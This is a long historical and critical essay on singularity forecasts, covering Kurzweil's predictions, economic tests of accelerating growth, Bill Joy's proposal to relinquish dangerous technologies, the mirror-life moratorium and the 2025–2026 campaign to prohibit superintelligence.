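Kurzweil expected three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and by robotics he meant human-level AI. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that biotechnology would overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing in the 2010s. He expected that in the 2020s robots the size of blood cells would repair the body from inside, and table-top machines would make almost any product from cheap materials. He advised people to stay healthy by existing means until then, because each stage would keep them alive for the next. He called death a tragedy and thought people had learned to call it good only because they had no alternative.

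Kurzweil expected these benefits to reach the poor too, because the price of information technology falls by about half every year. Mobile phones had gone from expensive and unreliable to cheap and good in about a decade, and he thought such a transition would take only two or three years by 2025.

Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines. Tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would connect its cells to computers, and in the 2030s the non-biological part would come to do most of a person's thinking. He therefore regarded the new intelligence as human even if it was not biological. Calling it human is a choice of words, much like Moravec's talk of children, and does not determine how the machines would treat people who declined to merge. Kurzweil thought they would behave like devoted servants, since looking after everyone else would take only a trivial part of their power.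 But being able to look after people easily does not mean they would want to.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil was more doubtful about whether a person could survive the move into a machine. He imagined a scanner copying his brain into a computer while he slept. The copy would remember his life and claim to be him, but he would still be in bed and would object if someone offered to dispose of his old brain. He then imagined surgeons replacing his neurons with electronic ones, a few at a time. After each operation he and his friends would agree that he was the same man, yet the end result would be the same as making the copy and destroying the original. Kurzweil did not resolve the puzzle. He also accepted that no objective test can prove that a machine is conscious, and predicted only that people would come to believe machines that claimed to be. The promise of living indefinitely as software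 depends on these questions, because if the original person dies in the process, the copy's long life does little for them.

### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029, and he set the singularity at 2045. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that it is unclear why a factor of a billion should mark the event, or why the human-level machines of the early 2030s would not already transform the world. This is a good objection because a double exponential curve has no special date, so he had to pick a threshold, and 2045 is much less informative than 2029. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates and still expected people to merge with AI.

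Several of his other forecasts have already come due.

| Forecast | Date he gave | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and contact lenses replace computer screens | 2009 | No |
| A supercomputer does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his 2005 estimate for the brain | About 2010 | Yes, in 2011 |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | 2011 | No |
| Computers read and understand documents by themselves | 2010s | Partly by 2020, and well since |
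| Biotechnology overcomes most major diseases | 2010s | No |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2020 | No |
| Table-top machines make almost any product | 2020s | No, with three years left |
| AI matches human intelligence | 2029 | In many fields, with three years left |

The forecast that computers would disappear into people's glasses by 2009 also appears in *Accelerating Intelligence*. Kurzweil's forecasts did best when they needed only better computers, and badly when they also needed new medicine, new factories or new habits. Even his computing forecasts predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In 2025 a $2,000 graphics card did about 10¹⁴ calculations a second at ordinary precision, so $1,000 bought about a two-hundredth of the computing power he had predicted for 2020. AI programs can use lower-precision arithmetic, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

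Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks remarkably good, considering that he was already making it a quarter of a century earlier. By November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, though no robot could yet do a plumber's job. Kurzweil was less accurate about the method. He thought the most promising way to produce the software was to scan the brain in detail and copy its design. But his 2001 essay also mentions training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's literature, which is close to what engineers did.

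### Why he accepted the danger

Kurzweil did not expect the future to be safe. The 2005 book has a chapter of about 35 pages on the dangers, and near the beginning he calls the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian". He considered engineered viruses the most urgent threat, because the tools for making them were much more widespread than those for making an atomic bomb. He also feared self-copying nanobots, and imagined a government or an extremist group putting trillions of invisible ones into the water supply to monitor or even control people's thoughts.

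Kurzweil wanted much more spending on defence, and proposed to Congress a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project that could quickly sequence a new virus, design a drug against it and start production. In 2020 scientists did something similar by a different method, designing a vaccine against Covid-19 within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, though testing and manufacture took most of the year.

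Kurzweil still thought the benefits would outweigh the harm, and he argued mainly from history. Hardly anyone today, he said, would go back to the poverty and disease of two centuries ago, even though people then would have thought it mad to live with today's dangers. Many people still lived in such conditions, and millions had cancer, so stopping technological progress would also lead to deaths. He thought that giving up whole fields of technology would only drive the work underground.

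Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. Experts had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences developed alongside the viruses and kept the damage far below the value of the networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone by arguing that people are more willing to release them, and less determined to stop them, for that reason. He expected society to respond much more seriously to a lethal threat.

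The weakness of both arguments is that they concern harms that leave survivors, who can repair the damage and improve the defences. A defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attacks is excellent protection against computer viruses. But in a thousand attacks there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through, so the same defence would be inadequate if each attack could kill most of humanity. Kurzweil is right that people would try harder, but they would need to do far better than they have with computers.

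His answer to hostile AI was weaker still. Asked what would protect people from it, he said a more intelligent AI, arguing that history shows the more intelligent civilisation prevails. That helps only if the more intelligent AI is on humanity's side. In the book he admitted there could be no absolute protection. He put his hope in an open market, where products advance in small steps and each has to win acceptance, as the best way to give AI widely shared values.

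### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil wanted to show that computing was part of a much older acceleration. He listed events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and plotted how long ago each happened against the time until the next. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line. Complex cells appeared two billion years after life began, while the Web came only 14 years after the personal computer.

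Critics suspected that Kurzweil had chosen events to fit his trend. In response, he plotted 15 lists compiled by other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and got much the same line. He also plotted 28 clusters of events that the physicist Theodore Modis had derived by combining such lists.

The agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all look back from the present. People know more about recent events and divide them more finely, so the gaps between listed events shrink towards whatever date the list is made. A list made in 1300 might also have shown a singularity approaching. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since no bias could hide a billion years of evolutionary innovations in bacteria. But the bias is hardest to remove from the last few centuries, which matter most for the forecast.

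Later events provide another check on the trend. If milestones came about once every 14 years around 1991, and the rate doubled every decade, about ten more should have occurred by the end of 2026, each as important as the personal computer or the Web. Smartphones, gene editing and modern AI are good candidates, but it is hard to find ten.

Modis himself rejected Kurzweil's conclusion. He argued that natural growth follows S-curves, that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and that his own milestones fit an S-curve on which the pace of change was already near its peak. Kurzweil replied that individual methods level off while the series as a whole continues. He thought the series could draw on almost unlimited resources, because each stage adds to the available tools and people keep coming up with new ideas.

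A series of methods can end, however. Passengers moved from horses to trains, then to propeller aircraft and jets, and top speeds rose for more than a century, but airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Kurzweil could answer that his law applies most precisely to information technology, where new computing methods did replace old ones. But his argument that cheap chips would lead to long life and wealth also relied on his claim that everything of value would eventually become information technology.

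*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) objects that Kurzweil treats his law of accelerating returns as proof that the singularity is inevitable. He did find a real regularity in computing, and it lasted longer than most experts expected. But his exponential curve and Modis's S-curve both fit the early data, so neither can show when a series of inventions will end.

### Cheap computing and the rest of the economy

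In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested whether the effects of cheap computing were spreading. He started from the fact that people can't eat a computer's output, so computing's effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other things.

Suppose productivity grows by 50 per cent a year in information and 1 per cent a year in everything else. If people spend a tenth of their money on information, overall growth is 5.9 per cent. As information gets cheaper, people buy more of it. If its share of spending rises as a result, growth rises towards 50 per cent. If its share falls to a hundredth, growth drops to about 1.5 per cent, and further progress in computing hardly matters. The same reasoning applies to companies that can replace workers with computers. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes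 a simulation by Nordhaus in which machines replace labour fairly easily and economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Nordhaus derived seven tests from this theory and applied them to American data. Five were evidence against a singularity. Productivity, for example, had grown by an average of 1.3 per cent a year since 1949, with no sign of acceleration. The other two supported a singularity, because capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of capital made up of software and other information. But at the recent pace, capital's share of income would not reach the level at which growth takes off in his model until about 2100.

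Defenders of Silicon Valley replied that the statistics miss free services such as maps and search. Nordhaus estimated the value of people's private time online at about $135 billion a year. His stated assumptions give about $400 billion, so he seems to have divided by three an extra time. Even the higher figure would have added only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over twenty years, so his conclusion stands.

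Nordhaus (2021) published a revised version, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now tracks his indicators. The lab's researchers caution that a positive result would be consistent with explosive growth but would not prove it was coming. The recent evidence is mixed. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates that American productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent in 2025, slightly below its long-run average. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), thought AI was already making a large contribution, because technology companies were producing more with fewer workers. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises when companies cut surplus hours after a disruption.

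These tests would detect a singularity that had begun to change the economy, but they are poor at predicting one. A machine that can replace only some workers has a limited effect because the work it can't do slows the rest. That limit would disappear if machines could do all the work. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models. Nordhaus illustrated this condition by writing that AI would have to read bedtime stories and change flat tyres. He called his conclusion tentative and suggested repeating the tests.

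Kurzweil's economic forecasts have done badly. In 2001 he wrote that the economy's growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. That would have raised it from 3.5 per cent to 14 per cent by 2020, but American growth has averaged a little over 2 per cent. He also joked that readers would gain $40 trillion by understanding his essay, since share prices ought to triple once investors thought exponentially. American shares fell for most of the next two years. A review of such claims by the Foundation for American Innovation quotes a forecast that the national debt would look like a molehill by 2040, but so far the debt has roughly doubled relative to the economy.

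Medicine is the clearest example of information becoming cheaper faster than its benefits arrive. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000, a faster drop than in the price of computing, but American life expectancy rose by only about two years between 2000 and 2024. Researchers still had to find out what the genes do, and then develop and test drugs. Kurzweil's defenders can reply that AI may now speed up the research, though drugs would still have to go through trials.

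### The charge of religion

According to Kushner's *When Humans & Machines Merge*, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier called the singularity "a new religion" and "a particularly kooky one". He compared it to the coming of the Messiah and said that fanatics always expect the end of time to come within their own lifetimes.

Kurzweil had invited the comparison with religion by writing that evolution moves towards infinite knowledge, beauty and love without ever reaching them, and so approaches what people call God. He described freeing the mind from biology as a spiritual quest, and expected intelligence to fill the universe until it "wakes up". But he insisted that these remarks were about where the process led and were not his reason for expecting it. His reason was that companies would build smarter machines because customers pay for them.

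In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers escape a flawed world and receive perfect new bodies in a kingdom to come. He also thought that such promises brought roboticists prestige and funding. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, saw the singularity as part of a long history of movements that expected a sudden golden age. He warned that this expectation can make people passive, because they think the outcome is fixed, or lead them to misjudge the dangers.

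The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later made a more political criticism. They coined "TESCREAL" for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the group's ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its promise of utopia excuses AI companies from dealing with the harm they do now. The label reflects real connections, since many of the same people and donors appear in several of these movements, but it obscures a serious disagreement between those who want to build superintelligence quickly and those who want to stop it.

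The comparison with religion can explain why the idea attracts such loyalty, why it usually survives failed predictions, and perhaps why forecasters choose the dates they do. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, his predicted date for the singularity. He takes great care of his health and might live that long. A forecaster with so much to gain is easily tempted to read the evidence hopefully, so his confidence should count for little.

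Kurzweil's motives don't change the evidence. The price of computing fell as he predicted, but life expectancy did not take off, though he hoped for both. People have long wished to fly and to cure plagues, just as they have wished for paradise, and engineers and doctors eventually achieved the first two. Gebru and Torres's complaint about present harms doesn't depend on the forecast, because it is wrong for companies to mistreat workers or misuse data whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2045.

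### Altman's gentle singularity

The most influential recent version of the optimistic case comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he declared that "the takeoff has started" and was much less strange than people might have expected. He thought people would quickly get used to each new wonder and then ask for the next. In the 2030s, he predicted, they would still love their families and swim in lakes, but intelligence and energy would be abundant.

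Altman's mechanism is close to Kurzweil's. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes several simultaneous loops in which AI speeds up research, which produces better AI and better robots, and these build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. Altman added robots that could build other robots and data centres. They would make physical things cheaper as well as information, which addresses part of Nordhaus's objection. Altman expected AI systems to reach new insights in 2026, which they did in mathematics, and thought useful robots might arrive in 2027.

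Altman left out most of what made Kurzweil's vision strange. He gave life extension and robots in the bloodstream no significant role in his essay and mentioned merging with machines only briefly. Kurzweil had defined the singularity as change too fast for unenhanced people to follow. The event Altman described barely meets that definition if people can adapt as comfortably as he expected.

There is little evidence that the singularity would be gentle. People adapted easily to AI that answered questions, but that shows little about how they would adapt to AI that does most jobs or runs its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, praised Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that things would go badly by default. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up the thesis of Altman's essay as "AI is all upside". That is a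 little unfair, since Altman wrote that developers must first solve the problem of making AI do what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

Altman did not explain what OpenAI would do if the first task took longer than its competitors were willing to wait. In July 2026, he said he was thinking about what comes after superintelligent AI for the first time in more than a decade, according to Fortune (2026). Kurzweil, who was not selling superintelligent AI, devoted a whole chapter to the dangers, compared with Altman's few paragraphs.

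## Bill Joy and the proposal to give up dangerous technologies, 2000–2005

Kurzweil's hopes alarmed Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy was with the philosopher John Searle in a conference hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 when he met Kurzweil. Kurzweil said he expected people to become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor. After reading part of the unpublished *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he felt sure it understated the dangers.

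Joy (2000) set out his fears in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he had helped to create the Java programming language, three microprocessors and a widely used version of the Unix operating system.

The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most describes a society that lets machines make more and more of its decisions because they make better ones than people do. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people, who depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. After reading the passage, Joy discovered that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski's scenario is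 in one respect more disturbing than Good's story about the off switch, because it doesn't require any machine to scheme.

Joy took the passage to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In Kaczynski's scenario, people lose control because each step is small and convenient, so Hillis's answer is a poor one.

### Knowledge in place of uranium

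Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called GNR. He argued that engineered organisms, nanobots and robots could all copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could keep growing. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many". He had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that runaway copying could disable a machine or a network, and he feared the same process in the physical world.

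Joy also argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be much easier to obtain than earlier weapons. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. The new technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that companies were developing them for profit, while nobody made money by publicising the risks.

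An attack becomes more likely as more people become able to make such a weapon, even if the average person is no more dangerous than before. If each person able to make it has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year, the chance of at least one attack in twenty years is about 0.2 per cent with 100 such people and about 86 per cent with 100,000.

Joy overstated his claim that knowledge alone is enough to use dangerous technologies. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, and its attempts at biological attacks still failed. Practical skill is hard to learn from a document. Tools that replace skill would make Joy's claim more accurate, so it works better as a forecast than as a description of 2000. He also expected nanotechnology to advance too quickly, as he thought a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

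Joy rejected two other ways to escape the danger. Some people wanted to settle space as soon as possible, but he objected that most of humanity would stay behind and that the settlers might take the danger with them. He rejected Drexler's active shields because a shield might attack the living world, much as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He thought defences against genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats.

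Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. He also quoted Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". These estimates are compatible, so Joy and Kurzweil could agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do.

### What relinquishment would require

Joy proposed relinquishment, which means giving up research or technology that people judge too dangerous. He wanted to limit such technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not specify which kinds, and his critics mostly assumed he meant whole fields.

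Joy's main precedent was the American decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons. He explained that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would eventually have armed hostile states and terrorists. By this reasoning, a leading country has a selfish motive to stop work on any weapon that is much harder to invent than to imitate. The precedent is good evidence that a country can stop by itself, but poor evidence that rivals will follow, because the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme.

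Joy used the atomic scientists as a warning. They began work on the bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test was nearly ready. Some of the scientists thought the effort should stop, but their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, argued for continuing. Some had also worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they went ahead after a revised calculation put the danger at three in a million. In 1946 the United Nations received a plan to place atomic weapons work under an international agency, but countries never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that such projects become harder to stop as they progress, so people have to set limits early.

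Joy admitted that it would be difficult to verify that everyone had stopped. He argued that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests and measure radioactivity, and nuclear technology's military and commercial uses were reasonably separate. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) have no such clear division. Inspectors would have to check ordinary companies and computer networks, on a scale that no treaty had attempted. Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy, and he suggested new legal protection for inventions so that companies could let inspectors in without losing their secrets.

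He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He wrote that he would have to stop his own work on reliable software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that refusing to work has limited effect. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, but the others carried on. An oath would be more useful for exposing secret work, because one honest witness may be enough to reveal it.

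Joy's argument about access creates a problem for relinquishment, the remedy he proposed. If a small group needs only knowledge and ordinary equipment, inspectors are unlikely to find every group. Relinquishment therefore works best before anyone has the knowledge, while acquiring it still takes a large and expensive team. Joy understood this, and wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can spread freely once they are out. But to act that early, people would have to recognise the danger before anyone had seen it.

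### The critics

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that GNR technologies were feasible and dangerous, and he often defended Joy against people who thought they were impossible. But he disputed the premise that people could give up broad fields of research. He argued, for example, that a government could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because engineers in every industry were making things smaller. Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski, who had argued that people can't keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, since medicine depends on chemistry, computing and a rich economy. Von Neumann had made a similar case against bans in 1955.

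Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed that researchers not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle suggested a design in which machines contain no instructions for copying themselves and have to request them from a secure central server. Kurzweil wanted to combine such rules with regulation, police surveillance and faster work on defences.

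He again cited defences against computer viruses as a precedent. But nobody can send a fix to millions of human bodies overnight, as a software company can to computers.

Joy and Kurzweil were closer than the debate suggested. Joy once wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", which could mean limits as narrow as Kurzweil's. If so, they disagreed mainly about whether defences would be ready in time and safe to build. In CIO's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil said that GNR "cannot be stopped" and that broad relinquishment would distract people from developing defences.

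In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid attacked the premise that these technologies were out of control. They wrote that forecasters in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties brought nuclear power's expansion nearly to a halt. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers began to boycott them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid thought futurists tended to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

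They were right that Joy skipped some very large steps, as the slow progress of nanotechnology has shown. But their examples concern companies that the public can see, and shoppers can't boycott a secret laboratory. Boycotts also failed to stop genetically modified crops, which farmers now grow on about 200 million hectares.

Brown and Duguid also described warnings such as Joy's as self-unfulfilling prophecies. In their view, Thomas Malthus had helped to prevent the famines he predicted by warning society about them. That is doubtful, since farmers had reason to want bigger harvests whether or not they had heard of Malthus. Even if it is true, the example supports Joy, because relinquishment would be one way for society to respond to a warning.

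Brown and Duguid's comments on robots have aged badly. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and learning of a five-year-old. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a later version of their reply to Joy, they agreed with him that self-copying technologies pose a profound challenge.

The Extropian philosopher Max More attacked the premise that people would lose little by relinquishment, and he thought relinquishment had practically no chance of working. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them cures, wealth and military power. If only responsible people gave them up, the technologies would be left to people "full of hatred". The sick would also go on dying of diseases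 that the new technologies might cure, and More called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time.

More's argument about the harm of delay depends on how much danger the delay would remove. Around 2000, about 50 million people died each year. Suppose that new technology would eventually prevent all these deaths, an assumption that favours More's argument, and that relinquishment delayed it by ten years. The delay would then result in 500 million deaths, or about 8 per cent of the world's population. If only people alive at the time count, relinquishment would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction would be enough. This calculation cannot settle More's further objection that mere survival is inadequate. He would not necessarily choose relinquishment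 even if it improved humanity's chances.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, disputed that people can tell in advance which technologies to give up. In an excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that even with hindsight, nobody can say whether cars have been good or bad on balance. This is a good objection to abandoning a whole field, but cars are a hard case because they have brought both great benefits and great harm. The decision is easier for a technology that might kill a large part of humanity and has few uses.

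### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which caused one of the deadliest epidemics in history. The American government put the full genome in a public database. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005), Kurzweil called publishing the genome extremely dangerous and demanded that it be removed.

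On 17 October he and Joy published an article in *The New York Times*. In the passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, they call for international agreements by scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological viruses. In another passage, reprinted on the Politech email list, they would allow researchers to publish particular findings but suggest sharing the precise genome only with scientists who provide suitable security assurances.

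The article is strong evidence that the two camps overlapped. Kurzweil, the defender of progress, wanted to restrict knowledge, as his narrow form of relinquishment allowed, but the genome stayed public. Joy was now asking for a crash programme of defence, although five years earlier he had considered defences against GNR unachievable, undesirable or both. Their proposals also conflicted to some extent, because scientists working on defences may need the data that others could misuse.

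### Mirror life

The clearest recent attempt at relinquishment began in December 2024 and concerns mirror life, organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has made such an organism. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned that mirror bacteria might escape many of the natural defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and might irreversibly harm people, animals and plants.

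The warning's 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health. Some had spent years working towards mirror life. One signatory, the geneticist George Church, had promoted it in his book *Regenesis*, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It called for rules against research with that goal and for funders to state clearly that they would not pay for it. It also recommended controls on some of the steps that lead to mirror organisms. It proposed no new restrictions on useful research into mirror molecules, such as possible medicines, and said most work on synthetic cells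 should continue.

Adamala and colleagues did not trust built-in safeguards of the kind Kurzweil had recommended. A laboratory could try to make a mirror organism that can't survive outside the lab, but accidents could still happen, and someone else could remove the safeguard. They argued that making the first mirror organism is the hardest step, so the best time to stop is before it exists, which resembles Joy's point about biological weapons. They thought the first mirror organism was at least a decade away.

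The call has been well received. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that the group set up a fund to continue the discussion, which led to a series of international meetings. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, that a Chinese and an American organisation jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life in February 2026, and that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a briefing the next month. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

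These are only recommendations, and no international treaty forbids the work. Participants at a British government meeting noted that bad actors could ignore any agreement. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might think, despite wide agreement among experts. MacKenzie and colleagues propose an optical test that could help check compliance with a future law. Joy wanted this kind of verification, but the test has yet to be developed.

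Some scientists want a more open debate about mirror bacteria. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes possible benefits such as more stable medicines and long-term information storage. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, two former members of an American biosecurity board argue for weighing risks and benefits before each dangerous experiment, since well-informed people often disagree about how to value them. This approach works for research whose failures people can contain, but less well for a self-copying organism that nobody could recall.

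Most of the objections to Joy's proposal do not apply to a ban on mirror life. The ban would be narrow, as Kurzweil wanted. It would prevent few cures, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror organisms, so More's complaint has little force. Nobody yet has a product to protect. The proposal's success so far is therefore encouraging for similar cases, but it is weak evidence about technologies that companies already sell.

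### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Superintelligence is a much harder case. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and by the end of the month there were almost 65,000.

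The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American military. Political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The support was unusually broad, though signing takes little effort and many of them have no say over what the companies build.

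The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also reports the institute's poll, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent did not want a race, but the poll found only that 5 per cent supported the existing unregulated development. People who want regulation may still want their country to build superintelligence first.

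The demand soon spread to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which unions, religious groups and parents' organisations endorsed. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* adds that nobody should design AI systems to copy themselves, the same ability that had worried Joy. In June 2026 Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argued that governments should agree to prohibit superintelligence because no known method would keep it under human control.

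Politicians took up the idea that autumn. On 8 September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK and commit the government to seeking an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, reports both efforts and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who said that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's conduct is roughly what Joy had hoped for from his oath. Miotti credits Coxon with alerting lawmakers.

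The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI responded by calling for "pacing", which Miotti considers useless against the risk of extinction. World leaders at the United Nations also called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these calls but asked for practical solutions. Neither the British nor the American proposal had become law by early December 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released more capable models in November.

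More's objection about lost benefits is much stronger for superintelligence than for mirror life, because superintelligence might cure diseases and make people richer. The signatories reply that AI built for particular tasks could provide most of these benefits. Such systems can do a good deal, but the most capable AI in 2026 was general-purpose, and nobody knows how much people would lose under a ban.

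It is also difficult to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, as Joy had warned. The institute's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. But the statement's preamble, as quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. AI already outperforms most people on many difficult subjects, so a law based on the press release might apply years earlier than one based on the preamble.

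Joy expected the new technologies to need no large facilities, but training the most capable AI still requires them, which would help inspectors. This advantage ends once training is over, because anyone with access to the finished model's files can copy them.

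## Yudkowsky and Bostrom: from hastening the singularity to making it safe, 1996–2008

Joy wanted to stop dangerous research before the knowledge spread. Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared many of the same technologies but still wanted superintelligence, so they had to work out how people could build it and survive. Bostrom had argued in 1998 that a superintelligence's values would largely determine the outcome. Yudkowsky spent about six years trying to hasten the singularity before he concluded that his plans would have ended in disaster.

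### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky read about the singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 email, he recalled reading that the future would reach a place where "extrapolation breaks down", and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the book, aged 17, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity", which he announced to the Extropians' email list in *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996). The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

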